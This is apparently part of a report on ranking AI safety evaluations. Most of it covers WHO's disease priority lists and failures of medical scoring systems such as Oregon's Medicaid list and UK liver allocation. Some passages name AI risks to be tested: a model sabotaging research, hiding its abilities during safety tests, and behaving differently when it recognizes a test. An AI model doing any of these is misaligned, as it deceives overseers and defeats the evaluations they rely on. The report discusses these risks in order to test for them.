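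When risks overlap, a team can define each option by its causal pathway: what starts the harm, which AI capability it depends on and who gets hurt. "An untrained person follows a model's instructions to make a pathogen" and "an AI agent obtains a pathogen on its own initiative" are different pathways, although both could involve dangerous capabilities. Defining options this way makes each imagined catastrophe more likely to belong to only one of them.

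Dividing risks into narrow pathways makes the list much longer. Saeri and colleagues kept their broad categories because a finer division would have overburdened the experts. Narrow pathways can also make a large risk look like several small ones, so a team should add up the harm from all the pathways that one test would cover before ranking evaluations.

Even distinct pathways can need similar tests, so the team should update its scores after each choice. Suppose it has screened out A and D and has room for two projects, and someone has split C into two sabotage projects, each with C's scores. With the example's original weights, each sabotage project gets 66.5 and B gets 64.5, so the team would choose both sabotage projects. But once the team has committed to one sabotage test, the other would fill a smaller gap. If its gap score drops from 80 to 20, its total drops to 54.5, and the team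 would choose B second. The drawback is that the team has to do another round of scoring after every choice.

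## How health agencies rank emerging threats and research topics

The World Health Organization (WHO) has had to choose which dangerous diseases most need research without knowing which will cause the next emergency. Its R&D Blueprint, which member states requested in May 2015, is meant to shorten the wait for diagnostic tests, vaccines and treatments once an outbreak begins. The Blueprint's priority list is for severe diseases that could cause a public health emergency and for which these tools are missing or inadequate. The list is the closest medical precedent for choosing AI evaluations because its criteria cover both the size of a danger and the lack of tools against it.

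A panel drew up the first list informally in December 2015. WHO then developed a formal method built around MCDA and used it in 2017 and 2018.

### The 2017 ranking

*World Health Organization Methodology to Prioritize Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Si Mehand, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes how 24 experts from five continents applied the method in January 2017. The experts first had to shorten the list of candidates. They agreed to reanalyze every disease from the 2015 list, so they only had to choose among the new candidates.

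The experts in WHO's *2017 Annual review of diseases prioritized under the Research and Development Blueprint* (2017) used a Delphi process, as Saeri and colleagues later did for AI risks. Each expert scored ten diseases from 0 to 1,000, where 1,000 meant notable epidemic potential and no countermeasures available or in development. They then discussed the diseases and scored them again. The average score for severe fever with thrombocytopenia syndrome (SFTS), a viral disease spread by ticks, rose from 505 to 656, while the average for dengue fell from 361 to 267. WHO attributes these changes to the discussion, but the published averages and percentages are consistent with 19 scorers in the first round and only nine in the second, so part of the change may reflect who answered.

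The committee then set aside dengue and yellow fever, which already had large international programs. It also set aside seven diseases that nobody understood well enough to judge, and recommended basic research on them instead. Thirteen diseases remained. OpenAI's Research Categories serve a similar purpose to the group set aside for basic research.

A separate group of experts had already weighted eight criteria through pairwise comparisons in November 2016. Having different people weight the criteria and score the diseases makes it harder for anyone to choose weights that favor a particular disease. The criteria contained 39 statements, such as "There is widespread human to human transmission". For each statement, the committee members placed all the diseases on a scale from 0 to 10, where only the differences between diseases mattered.

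The results exposed two faults in the model. First, one statement covered whether a disease spreads between people at all, and another covered whether it spreads widely. Diseases that rarely spread between people earned points on the first, so they scored higher than the committee expected. Second, the criterion for missing countermeasures had a high weight but almost no effect on the ranking. Si Mehand and colleagues suggest this was because every disease on the short list lacked countermeasures. The criterion was therefore redundant, like the rent in the apartment example.

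The experts disagreed so much that the scores of many diseases overlapped, and the committee decided it could not rank the diseases directly from the scores. Instead, it used the scores to sort the diseases into two groups. Five diseases with high scores went straight onto the list: Ebola, Marburg, Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) and Zika. The committee discussed the other eight again and removed two, plague and hantaviral diseases. It published the final list in no order of priority.

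### The 2018 ranking

WHO repaired the redundant criterion by turning it into a screen. Diseases with adequate countermeasures or major programs of their own would drop out before scoring. A wider group of experts then weighted the remaining seven criteria in an online survey. Si Mehand, Al-Shorbaji and colleagues (2018), in *The WHO R&D Blueprint*, give the results:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
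| Human-to-human transmission | 23.87% |
| Severity or case fatality rate | 16.25% |
| Public health context of the affected area | 13.78% |
| Potential societal impacts | 12.85% |
| Evolutionary potential of the pathogen | 12.58% |
| Other factors, such as geographic range and links to biological weapons | 11.51% |
| Human/animal interface | 9.16% |

With these weights, a disease that never spreads between people can still earn up to 76% of the points. This is less of a problem than giving points to an AI evaluation nobody can build, because some diseases can cause serious outbreaks without human-to-human transmission. Rift Valley fever, for example, reaches people mainly from animals and mosquitoes.

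More than 90 experts could nominate diseases for the 2018 review, which produced a list of 20 new candidates. The same experts chose the most relevant ones, and six were added to the diseases carried over from 2017. A committee of 30 met in February 2018 and removed four of the six (cholera, leishmaniasis, West Nile virus disease and plague) because they were outside the Blueprint's scope. The committee scored the remaining diseases on 29 statements.

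The scores overlapped again. According to WHO's *2018 Annual review of diseases prioritized under the Research and Development Blueprint* (2018), the committee used them only to pick the four lowest-scoring diseases for further discussion. It quickly agreed to keep Rift Valley fever on the list. It could not agree on the other three (chikungunya, SFTS and a group of emerging enteroviruses), so it left them off but recommended more research on them.

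The two lists are similar, but the wording of some entries changed:

| 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|
| Arenaviral hemorrhagic fevers, including Lassa fever | Lassa fever |
| Crimean-Congo hemorrhagic fever | Crimean-Congo hemorrhagic fever |
| Filoviral diseases, including Ebola and Marburg | Ebola and Marburg |
| MERS | MERS and SARS |
| Other highly pathogenic coronaviral diseases, such as SARS | Only SARS, listed with MERS |
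| Nipah and related henipaviral diseases | Nipah and henipaviral diseases |
| Rift Valley fever | Rift Valley fever |
| SFTS | Left off, more research recommended |
| Zika | Zika |
| Any disease identified by WHO's procedure for new diseases | Disease X |

### A place for the unknown

Disease X stands for a serious international epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to cause human disease, or by a known pathogen that has changed, for example by becoming more transmissible. WHO reserved a place for it without scoring it against the named diseases, to encourage research that would help against many pathogens, including undiscovered ones.

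France's High Council for Public Health scored Disease X, a placeholder for a disease not yet discovered, alongside known diseases. In *Prioritisation of infectious diseases from a public health perspective*, 98 physicians rated 95 diseases or groups of diseases on ten criteria, and Disease X was among the 15 high priorities. The criteria included incidence and case fatality rates, which can't be measured for an undiscovered disease, so the physicians could only rate a disease they imagined. Their scores for Disease X may show how worried they were, but aren't comparable with the scores for measles or Ebola.

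WHO's approach suits AI evaluators better. A team could reserve a fixed share of its staff time, outside the ranking, for risks that nobody has named. It could spend that time on open-ended red-teaming, on collecting reports of strange model behavior, and on software for building and running new tests faster. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies' safety frameworks do little to look for unlisted risks, and the reserved time would address that weakness.

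MCDA cannot determine how large the reserve should be. The team would have to set the size first and protect it afterward, since a named risk with a high score will usually look more urgent than unplanned exploration. WHO also allowed for emergency reviews between its regular meetings, so a new disease could be added to the list. An evaluation team could do the same by agreeing in advance which kinds of incident should reopen the ranking.

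### COVID-19 and the list

COVID-19 emerged less than two years after the 2018 review. Whether WHO's method anticipated it depends on the year of the list. The 2017 list included "other highly pathogenic coronaviral diseases", which clearly covers COVID-19. In 2018, the committee wanted to name specific diseases instead of families, so it narrowed this entry to SARS and moved the other coronaviral diseases to a group that deserved more research but was not on the list. COVID-19 also fits the definition of Disease X, but so would almost any new epidemic.

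The committee discussed monkeypox, now called mpox, in 2018 and stressed its risks, but did not score it because too few experts had nominated it. Changing the weights therefore could not have put it on the list. Mpox became an international emergency in 2022.

Si Mehand and colleagues write that the WHO list aims to direct research toward diseases that urgently need it. WHO did not intend it as a forecast, but they point out that several of the listed diseases caused outbreaks in 2018, including Lassa fever in Nigeria, Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Nipah in India. This is weak evidence for the method, since these diseases had caused outbreaks before and almost anyone would have listed them.

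Even for a real forecast, one pandemic would be a poor test. Suppose a good method lists the next pandemic disease 60% of the time, and a poor method does so 30% of the time. Someone who is initially 50% confident that a method is good should be 67% confident after a hit and 36% confident after a miss. Either result leaves much doubt, and pandemics are too rare for many more tests.

A priority list is better judged by whether research on the listed diseases proves useful. Scientists studying MERS learned how to stabilize a coronavirus spike protein, and several COVID-19 vaccines used that technique, although much of the research began before WHO had a list. An AI evaluation can likewise be worth building if its methods later help test a different risk.

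### From single diseases to families

Starting in late 2022, more than 200 scientists evaluated 28 families of viruses and one group of bacteria for WHO, covering 1,652 pathogens in total. WHO's *Pathogens prioritization* (2024) describes a Delphi process within each family, followed by consensus meetings. A separate committee then reviewed the families together.

The WHO report recommends research on *priority pathogens*, which are known threats that need countermeasures. It also recommends research on *prototype pathogens*, which each represent a family and are chosen because work on them may help against their relatives. Finally, it recommends basic research on every pathogen family, even those with a low risk of causing an emergency.

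WHO explains the change with the "streetlight effect", named after the person who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because it is the easiest place to search. Research has focused on well-studied pathogens, but the next pandemic may come from a little-studied one, perhaps in a region with high biodiversity and few laboratories. Research on a prototype widens the range of pathogens that scientists understand. CEPI (2024), an international coalition that funds vaccine development, supported the change for similar reasons.

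The new approach also reversed the narrowing of 2018. The coronavirus entries now cover two whole subgenera, one of SARS relatives and one of MERS relatives, and the list also includes influenza, cholera, plague and mpox. WHO notes that its earlier reviews had called some of the new entries pathogens of concern or placed them outside the Blueprint's scope. For influenza, cholera and plague, the most important change was therefore to the list's scope, which reweighting the old criteria would not have altered.

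A drawback of broader categories is that a recommendation to study every family gives little help to a funder with money for three projects. The families also leave out some possible threats. The review *Confronting the known unknown* points out that WHO's lists have focused on viruses and bacteria, although fungi, parasites and prions could also cause a Disease X event.

For AI, a family could be a group of risks that depend on the same capability. For example, a model that sabotages research and one that hides its abilities during a safety test both have to deceive the people overseeing them. A team might choose sabotage as the prototype and design the test so that others can adapt it to other kinds of deception. Because people group AI risks by judgment, without the shared ancestry and biology that link related viruses, the team should check that the same method works on at least two of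 the risks before giving a project credit for helping with several.

### A ranking for Eastern Africa

A regional ranking published in February 2026 combines the scores differently. *Prioritisation and risk ranking of epidemic-prone diseases for emergency preparedness and response* (Kamara, Guyassa and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention held in Comoros in May 2023. The organizers collected records of outbreaks in the region from 2019 to 2022, and participants chose 22 diseases, including an unknown one. Of the 32 people eligible to score the diseases, 28 did so.

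The experts rated each disease from 1 to 4 on 19 criteria with equal weights. The researchers multiplied the average for epidemic potential by the average for severity to get a risk score out of 16. They kept preparedness separate so that readers could compare each disease's danger with the region's ability to respond.

Someone choosing where to invest might want to combine the two. The last column below does this by multiplying the published risk score by 5 minus the preparedness score, so that poor preparedness raises the total:

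| Disease | Risk | Preparedness | Risk × lack of preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola | 12.7 | 2.3 | 34.3 |
| Marburg | 11.8 | 2.1 | 34.2 |
| Cholera | 11.1 | 2.7 | 25.5 |
| COVID-19 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 20.8 |
| Measles | 8.6 | 3.0 | 17.2 |
| Crimean-Congo hemorrhagic fever | 8.2 | 2.0 | 24.6 |
| Rift Valley fever | 7.9 | 2.0 | 23.7 |
| Mpox | 6.3 | 2.0 | 18.9 |

Crimean-Congo hemorrhagic fever and Rift Valley fever both overtake COVID-19. The ratings are ordinal, so the exact products mean little, but the change in order is a reason not to choose research projects by danger alone. An AI evaluator who started from Saeri and colleagues' severity ranking would likewise need to factor in the gap in existing tests.

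The unknown disease had the lowest preparedness score, 1.6. The experts largely agreed on this score but disagreed about the disease's epidemic potential, as one would expect when its characteristics are unknown. Kamara and colleagues also warn that recent outbreaks of COVID-19 and Ebola may have influenced the experts. Choosing most of the candidates from recent outbreaks could strengthen that effect.

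### Checking whether a ranking is robust

Sensitivity analysis recalculates a ranking with other scores, weights or rules to see how much the result depends on those choices. After the 2017 review, Si Mehand and colleagues removed one criterion at a time, raised each weight by 20%, and doubled the largest weights. They also tried weights from a similar exercise in Kenya, which made Lassa fever and Rift Valley fever swap places. The diseases stayed in the same three groups throughout, and a different prioritization tool produced the same groups from the same data.

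The groups are therefore fairly robust to the choice of weights, but all these checks used the same experts' opinions. The committee noticed that the diseases with the most support had all caused major outbreaks recently, which suggests recall bias, the tendency to give too much importance to memorable events. If the experts overrated Ebola on most of the criteria, it would stay near the top under almost any weights.

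The A-to-D example is much less stable. Suppose the team has screened out projects A and D, leaving only B (emotional dependence on chatbots) and C (sabotage by a model). With the original weights, C leads by 66.5 to 64.5. If the team raises the likelihood weight by 20%, from 0.25 to 0.30, and shrinks the other weights in proportion, B leads by 66.2 to 64.1. The same test on each of the other three weights leaves C ahead. The choice therefore depends mainly on how much the team values likelihood, and a likelihood weight of about 0.27 is enough to reverse the order.

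Changing one weight at a time can miss combinations of small changes. Analysts can instead draw thousands of random sets of weights and count how often each option wins. The result depends on which weights they allow:

| Weights allowed | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|
| Any set of weights, all equally likely | 61% | 39% |
| Each weight within 20% of its original value | 27% | 73% |

The 61% is the share of all possible weights that favor B, including many that nobody on the team would accept, so it is not the probability that B is the better project. The 27% is more informative if the team has good reason to think its weights are accurate to within about 20%.

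With more options, analysts can report a rank interval, the range of places an option takes across the simulations. If all four projects stay in the model and any weights are possible, each can finish anywhere from first to fourth. With intervals this wide, the team cannot rank the projects from its scores without some agreement on the weights. But an option that always finishes in the top two is a safe choice even if the team never agrees.

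*A Rapid Literature Review of Multi-Criteria Decision Support Methods* (Zhao, Smith and colleagues, 2022) examined 54 studies that ranked health threats or interventions in wealthy countries. Of these, 37 analyzed uncertainty in some way and 17 did not. The most common method was varying the weights, used in 21 studies, while 12 varied the scores.

Varying the weights also leaves the model's other assumptions untested. In *A critical analysis of multi-criteria models for the prioritisation of health threats*, Montibeller, Patel and del Rio Vilas (2019) compared the assumptions in such models with good practice in value measurement. They proposed guidelines for simulating the effect of modeling choices and applied them to two published rankings. Poor choices caused what they call "severe variability", enough to change the order of the threats and potentially the policy recommendations. They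 conclude that health expertise does not make up for weak modeling.

For example, C's lead over B depends on B's severity score of 40. A slightly different severity scale could turn the same estimate of harm into a score of 50, and B would then win by 68 to 66.5 with no change in the weights. A team should therefore vary its scales as well as its weights. It should also vary its formula, since multiplying the scores favors B, as shown earlier.

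### Choosing topics for assessment

Health technology assessment (HTA) agencies make a similar choice when they decide which treatments to assess next. The Thai project that chose among nominated treatments used ratings as a basis for discussion, as WHO did. The French council also intended its ranking to guide research, so its criteria included the need for new preventive tools and the need for new treatments. Evaluators can similarly use a criterion for the gap in existing tests to identify where new tests are needed.

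The French project has two other features worth copying. A different group handled each task, with 17 people choosing the diseases, 77 weighting the criteria and 98 scoring the diseases. The analysts also converted the physicians' four-level ratings to numbers on a nonlinear scale, instead of assuming equal steps between levels.

It is harder to find out whether scoring changes which topics agencies choose. In 47% of the studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, the researchers reported that MCDA had helped decision-making, but they were judging their own projects. Most of the studies were also done mainly to develop or test a method, so there was often no real decision to change.

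SFTS was on WHO's 2017 list, scored among the lowest four diseases in 2018 and was then dropped. Rift Valley fever also scored among the lowest four but stayed on the list, so a low score led to a discussion but did not determine its outcome. An evaluation team could easily test whether scoring affects its own choice by having each member, before any scoring, write down the two projects they would build. If the final choice is the same, the scoring probably did not change it, though it may still have helped the team explain it.

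### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

WHO's experts had to judge poorly understood threats with partial information, as AI evaluators do. The steps around the Blueprint's weighted scores transfer best to AI: removing threats that others already cover, using the scores to find cases that need discussion, and reserving a place for unknown threats. The scores themselves are less reliable for AI because of four differences.

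Health rankings can take years to publish or update. WHO planned to review its list every year, but its 2024 report compares the new results with those of 2017 and 2018. Kamara and colleagues published their ranking almost three years after the workshop. A disease can change quickly, but many of the facts behind its score, such as which animals carry it, usually stay the same for years. A new AI model can change the likelihood of a harm and the feasibility of a test within months. A team should therefore rescore the affected projects after a major model release or incident rather than wait for an annual review.

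The Eastern African team could ask governments for the number of cases and deaths in each outbreak. An evaluator studying emotional dependence on chatbots may find surveys and reports of harm, but there are few incidents of sabotage by a model, and they come from very different settings. C's likelihood score of 30 is therefore much less certain than B's 90, and the sensitivity analysis should give it a wider range.

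*Adaptive actors.* Pathogens evolve, but not in response to WHO's list. Only one of the 39 statements in the 2017 model, which Si Mehand and colleagues set out in an appendix, concerned deliberate outbreaks. Deliberate misuse is central to many AI risks, and an attacker who learns what a test covers can try something else. A developer can also train a model to do well on a published test without making it safer. WHO benefits from publishing its priorities because funders and researchers can act on them. AI evaluators can also publish the risks they have chosen, but they may need to keep the test questions secret.

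Unlike a virus, an AI model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. The feasibility score of 40 for C may therefore be accurate for one model and too high for the next, so the team should check that the test still works on each new model before spending more time on it.

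## Scoring systems that failed in medicine

WHO's experts could overrule the scores before anyone acted on them. Other scoring systems have settled which treatments a state pays for, or which patient gets the next donor organ, with much less room for second thoughts. Five of them went wrong in ways that people have since traced to a particular fault:

| System | What it decided | Fault |
|---|---|---|
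| Oregon's treatment list, 1990 | Which treatments to cover for people on low incomes | Wrong inputs |
| Romania's drug scorecard, 2014 | Which drugs to reimburse | Borrowed judgements |
| US lung allocation score, 2023 | Who gets the offer of a donor lung | Unforeseen interaction |
| UK Transplant Benefit Score, 2018 | Who gets the offer of a donor liver | Truncated measure of benefit |
| US pandemic triage points, 2020 | Who would get intensive care in a shortage | Biased proxy |

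In each of these cases, the designers reduced several facts to one number and used that number to set the order. Not all of the systems are MCDAs, since Oregon ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness and the liver score predicts survival.

### Oregon's first list

In 1987, Oregon's legislature stopped paying for organ transplants under Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. *The Oregon Health Plan* (Bodenheimer, 1997) describes what followed. Coby Howard, a seven-year-old boy with leukemia who needed a bone marrow transplant, died amid much publicity. John Kitzhaber, an emergency physician and president of the state senate, then proposed covering everyone below the federal poverty level and paying for it by dropping the least valuable treatments. An 11-person commission had to identify those treatments.

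The commission paired each condition with a treatment, such as appendicitis with an appendectomy. Hundreds of specialists estimated patients' health with and without the treatment, and a telephone survey of 1,001 residents showed how much people minded various symptoms and limitations. The commission then ranked the pairs by their cost per unit of health gained:

cost of treatment / (improvement in quality of life × years it lasts)

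Treatments with lower results ranked higher. DiPrete and Coffman, who worked for the program, recall in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that cheap, effective treatments for minor problems ranked above moderately expensive ones for very serious conditions. One example was treatment for teeth that thumb-sucking had pushed out of line. The state might have paid for tooth caps but not for emergency appendix surgery.

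In an invented example, a $50 dental repair that improves quality of life by 0.1 for four years costs $125 per quality-adjusted year, and a $6,000 appendectomy that improves it by 0.95 for 48 years costs $132. The repair ranks higher because it costs less per quality-adjusted year, although the appendectomy produces 114 times as many of those years.

DiPrete and Coffman concluded that a cost-effectiveness formula cannot measure how important it is to treat a condition. An economist could reply that the order of these two treatments hardly matters, because both provide a lot of health for their cost, and a state gets the most health for its money by funding the most cost-effective treatments first. On this view, the list would be absurd only if the money ran out between the two.

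That defense assumes that the list ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness, which is doubtful. *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared the list with published economic studies and found a rank correlation of −0.08, or essentially no relationship. The commission had found few outcome studies, so most of its estimates rested on clinical experience. The survey was also crude. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, an appendix to a congressional evaluation, reports that respondents rated each symptom over the telephone as if it were permanent and their only problem. Wrong inputs therefore caused at least part of the failure, whether or not the formula was also flawed.

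The commissioners found the fault by reading the list, which conflicted with every commissioner's judgment. *Priority setting in health care*, a comparison of eight countries, instead attributes the change of method to a public outcry. Either way, the 1990 list never took effect, so in this case a check before launch worked.

For the next version, the commission sorted the pairs into 17 categories and ranked the categories. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, maternity care came second, and treatments that bring little or no improvement came last. The commission then ordered the pairs within each category by effectiveness and cost, and the commissioners moved some pairs by hand. The 1991 list had 709 pairs, of which the state proposed to fund the first 587. Its correlation with published cost-effectiveness was 0.39, higher than for the list the formula had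 produced.

The federal government rejected this plan in 1992 on the grounds that the survey might reflect prejudice against people with disabilities. The commission dropped the survey and reanalyzed each pair by the chance of death or disability with and without treatment. According to Bodenheimer, 85% of the items kept almost the same rank. This doesn't prove the method was robust, because the commissioners' own judgment shaped both versions and the survey had made little difference to the 1991 order.

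Oregon returned to a formula in 2006. Commissioners add up ratings for effects such as suffering and lost years of healthy life, then multiply the total by the treatment's effectiveness and by how often patients need medical care for the condition. They also weight categories of care, giving maternity care 100 and inconsequential care 1. An ineffective treatment now scores zero, unlike the placebo in the German heart sensor model.

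The plan expanded coverage, as Kitzhaber had wanted, adding more than 100,000 people to Medicaid by 1997. The share of Oregonians without insurance fell from 14% to 12% between 1991 and 1995, while the national share rose from 14% to 15%. But Health Economics Research's *Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Reform Demonstration* found that the list had not controlled spending as well as some in the state had hoped, partly because moving the funding line required federal approval. Much of the most expensive care also ranks high, so the funded treatments account for about 90% of the cost of the whole list.

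The commissioners' judgment clearly improved on the 1990 formula. *OTA Releases Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1992) found that the ranking ultimately depended on that judgment, because the data were entirely inadequate for a scientific ranking, and still called the exercise worthwhile. But when the legislature had relied on judgment without any list, it cut transplants, which the new plan covered again. The evidence therefore favors judgment within an explicit structure, although it concerns how sensible the rankings were and how many people were insured, not whether patients became healthier.

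### Romania's borrowed scores

By 2013, Romania had gone about five years without a major update to its list of publicly funded drugs, and it had few specialists who could assess the backlog. The scorecard it adopted in 2014 relied partly on richer countries' assessments. A drug earned points for favorable verdicts from French, British and German agencies, for the number of European Union countries that already paid for it, and for its effect on Romania's budget. A total of 80 or more led to unconditional reimbursement, 60 to 79 to a conditional agreement with the manufacturer, and anything lower to refusal.

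A foreign agency's verdict on a drug combines evidence about how well it works with a judgment that the benefit is worth the price. The evidence often applies in Romania too, but the judgment may not. Suppose a drug costs €15,000 more than the existing treatment and adds half a QALY, or €30,000 per QALY. A rich country may reasonably accept that. But if a poorer country's health service could gain a QALY elsewhere for €10,000, buying the drug would give one patient half a QALY while other patients would lose one and a half. The foreign agency may also have agreed to the drug only after a confidential discount that Romania would not get.

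The points also overlap because French, British and German assessors largely read the same trials. A drug can therefore earn points three times for one good trial, and a fourth time if other European countries then decide to pay for the drug.

Dankó and Molnár (2017), in *Balanced assessment systems revisited*, discuss these objections to their own model for middle-income countries, which resembles the Romanian one. It has two cutoffs and a criterion for public funding in similar countries. They concede that such funding is not a valid measure of a drug's value, but they kept the criterion because most governments consider it anyway and would accept only a scoring system that includes it. They also argue that a local cost-effectiveness study based on poor data may waste more than an imperfect foreign one. Later versions of their model put all foreign references into a single dimension and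 leave more room for local experts to judge a drug's medical benefit. This limits double counting, much as giving severity and irreversibility a shared weight would.

In their 2018 paper on poorer countries, Marsh and colleagues also see promise in adapting foreign evidence on effectiveness. But they advise caution, because an attempt to apply outside data in the Philippine health insurance scheme failed.

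Anyone could find the fault in Romania's scorecard by checking what each criterion's points indicate about Romanian patients or the Romanian budget. No incident exposed the fault, and the designers could have made this check before launch. They may well have known what they would find and accepted it in order to get started. Romania has since amended the scorecard several times.

The list had stopped changing under unaided judgment, so the scorecard was better at producing decisions, and companies could predict the result. It is much harder to establish whether those decisions were good, because a drug's score mostly reflects other countries' opinions of it.

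### The lung score and blood type O

On March 9, 2023, the US organ transplant network began ranking everyone waiting for a lung by a single score. Previously, it had offered each lung to one category of patients after another. To design the score, analysts first used thousands of past offers to infer the preferences implicit in the old policy. According to UNOS, the nonprofit that ran the network, the analysts then used the analytic hierarchy process to help the lung committee and the transplant community reconsider those preferences.

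The result is an additive model with 100 points. Expected survival on the waiting list and expected survival after a transplant count for 25 points each. Children get 20 points and people who once donated an organ get 5. Shorter travel can add up to 10 points. Height, immune sensitivity and blood type can each add up to 5 points for patients whose biology makes a match hard to find.

Blood type matters because patients with type O can accept lungs only from type O donors, while type O lungs suit almost everyone. Swanner (2023), in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, explains how the committee set the points. It took the proportion of donors whose blood type a patient could not accept, p, and converted it with a steep curve that gave the most help to the patients who were hardest to match:

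rating = (100^p − 1) / 99

For type O, p is 0.50 and the rating is 0.091, which gives 0.455 points when multiplied by the weight of 5. Only a patient who could accept no donor at all would have received the full 5 points. The committee had thus made a version of the range error, because it attached a weight of 5 to a scale from 0 to 1 when real patients' ratings covered less than a tenth of that scale.

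This would have mattered less under the old system, which generally offered a lung first to patients with the donor's own blood type. The new score dropped that priority so that very sick patients with a compatible but different type would not have to wait behind healthier ones. Together, the two changes made type O lungs available to everyone on nearly equal terms, while type O patients could still receive only type O lungs.

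The share of type O lungs that went to type O patients fell from 86.3% in the three months before the change to 67.5% in the three months after it. About half of all donors have type O, and type O patients made up about half of the waiting list, but their share of all lungs fell from 45.8% to 35.4%. Their transplants fell from 308 to 276, while those for every other blood type rose.

The committee had considered giving blood type more weight but decided against it because a 2021 simulation predicted more transplants for type O patients under every version of the score. The committee feared that giving these patients extra points would then be unfair to everyone else. But the simulation contained an error that let type O patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type. The real system correctly blocked incompatible transplants, which could kill the patient.

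The committee had put transplants by blood type in its monitoring plan, and the first report revealed the problem in July 2023. Lung programs had noticed growing queues of type O patients too. The network approved a correction on September 22 and introduced it five days later:

| Blood type | Donors the patient can't accept | Points from March 2023 | Points from September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
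| O | 50% | 0.455 | 5 |
| B | 38% | 0.2439 | 2.2382 |
| A | 14% | 0.0455 | 0.3032 |
| AB | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The weight of blood type is still 5. The committee stretched the scale so that type O gets the highest score, and made the curve less steep. Its analysts had also tried weights from 0 to 20, but changing the scale generally helped type O patients more without raising deaths on the waiting list.

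How much harm the error did is disputed. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that the network estimated about 35 fewer transplants for type O patients than expected in the first three months, and did not raise that number in its six-month report. A University of Colorado team put the loss at 138. Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, estimate that if the corrected score had applied from the start, type O patients would have received 58 more transplants and type A patients 48 fewer. Total deaths on the waiting list would have stayed at about 105, with roughly five fewer among type O patients and four more among type A. So the error seems to have shifted deaths from type A to type O patients without adding to the total. Lyden, Valapour and colleagues work for the registry that ran the faulty simulation, so an outside estimate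 would be useful too.

Lyden and colleagues found that once the correction was made, the transplant rate for type O patients rose by 29%, after adjustment for differences such as medical urgency, but was still the lowest of the four blood types.

The new score still did better overall than the system it replaced. *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent*, from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, compares the score's first year with the period before it. The rate of deaths and removals for being too sick fell by 29%, from 24 to 17 per 100 patient-years. Valapour's earlier simulations had predicted 36% to 47% fewer deaths on the waiting list. The typical distance between donor and transplant hospitals doubled, from 192 to 385 nautical miles. HRSA's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* found no change in survival six months after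 the transplant.

A check before launch could easily have caught this fault. Someone could have counted the simulated transplants between incompatible blood types, which should have been zero. Or the committee could have reasoned that type O patients can only receive lungs from type O donors, so each type O lung given to someone else leaves one fewer for them. This case is not evidence about unaided judgment, because the old system also ranked patients by rules and scores. But the committee's first instinct, to ask whether blood type needed more weight, was sounder than the simulation it used to answer that question.

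### The liver score and younger patients

Until 2018, the United Kingdom offered most donor livers to transplant centers by geographic zone, and doctors at each center chose among their own patients according to need. Since March of that year, a national list has ranked most adults by their Transplant Benefit Score. NHSBT (NHS Blood and Transplant), which runs the scheme, defines the score as

benefit = M2 − M1

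where M2 is the patient's estimated survival over the five years after a transplant with the liver on offer, and M1 is the estimated survival over five years on the waiting list. Age, blood tests and other facts about the patient affect both estimates.

Because both estimates stop at five years, the score ignores everything a transplant adds after that. Two invented patients show the effect:

| Patient | Years of life without a transplant | Years of life with one | Full gain | Gain within five years |
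|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 3 | 30 | 27 | 2 |
| Aged 65 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 4 |

The younger patient stands to gain three times as many years but gets half the score.

*Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) found that the UK's liver allocation scheme had redirected livers from younger to older patients. The algorithm predicted nearly the same median survival after a transplant, 1,573 days for younger patients and 1,599 for older ones, out of a possible 1,826. Without a transplant, it predicted 861 days for younger patients and only 263 for older ones. The score therefore depended mostly on how soon a patient was predicted to die without a transplant. Older patients could score high enough for a likely offer while their disease was still below the usual minimum severity for a transplant, whereas many younger patients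 had to become extremely ill first. American and Eurotransplant programs did not favor patients by age in this way.

Doctors had already raised concerns about the algorithm in a letter to the Lancet. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) reported that the algorithm produced results that made no medical sense, and called for more transparency.

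The scheme also has strengths. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation, run before launch, that compared ranking by benefit with the existing system, ranking by need, and ranking by expected results. In the simulation, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gained the most years of life. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* reports that waiting-list deaths fell in the first two years, with no loss of survival after transplants. Attia and colleagues also found that death rates became equal across age groups. Someone who thinks the patient closest to death should come first might see the shift toward older patients as a success.

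But the scheme's stated measure is benefit, which makes the five-year limit hard to defend. The designers may have had little choice at first, since long-term predictions need long-term records. Even then, they could have compared hypothetical patients who differed only in age, or rerun the ranking with rough estimates for ten and twenty years. Either check would have exposed the problem before launch, although deciding what to do about it would still have been a value judgment.

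NHSBT has since worked on updating the score. Its analysts re-estimated the survival models and ran simulations with different years of patient data as the baseline. Their paper still defines benefit over five years, so it leaves out any benefit after that, which better estimates of the first five years can't correct.

Before the score was introduced, doctors at the centers could take a young patient's whole future into account, but more people died waiting. Other aspects of liver care may have improved at the same time, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the comparison suggests that the flawed score did better overall than the local judgment it replaced, though it did worse for some young patients.

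### Pandemic triage points

In early 2020, many US states and hospitals wrote rules for deciding who would get a ventilator if COVID-19 left them with too few. Most of these rules used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), in which doctors rate six organ systems from 0 to 4 and add the ratings, for a worst possible total of 24. Researchers devised it in the 1990s to describe the severity of illness in patients with serious infections. Like the ratings behind hospitals' risk priority numbers, its points are ordinal.

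A widely copied scheme from the University of Pittsburgh gave patients 1 to 4 points depending on their SOFA score, plus 2 for a major chronic illness or 4 for an illness likely to kill them within a year. Patients with the fewest points would get priority. The aim was to save as many lives as possible and to spare doctors from making such choices alone at the bedside.

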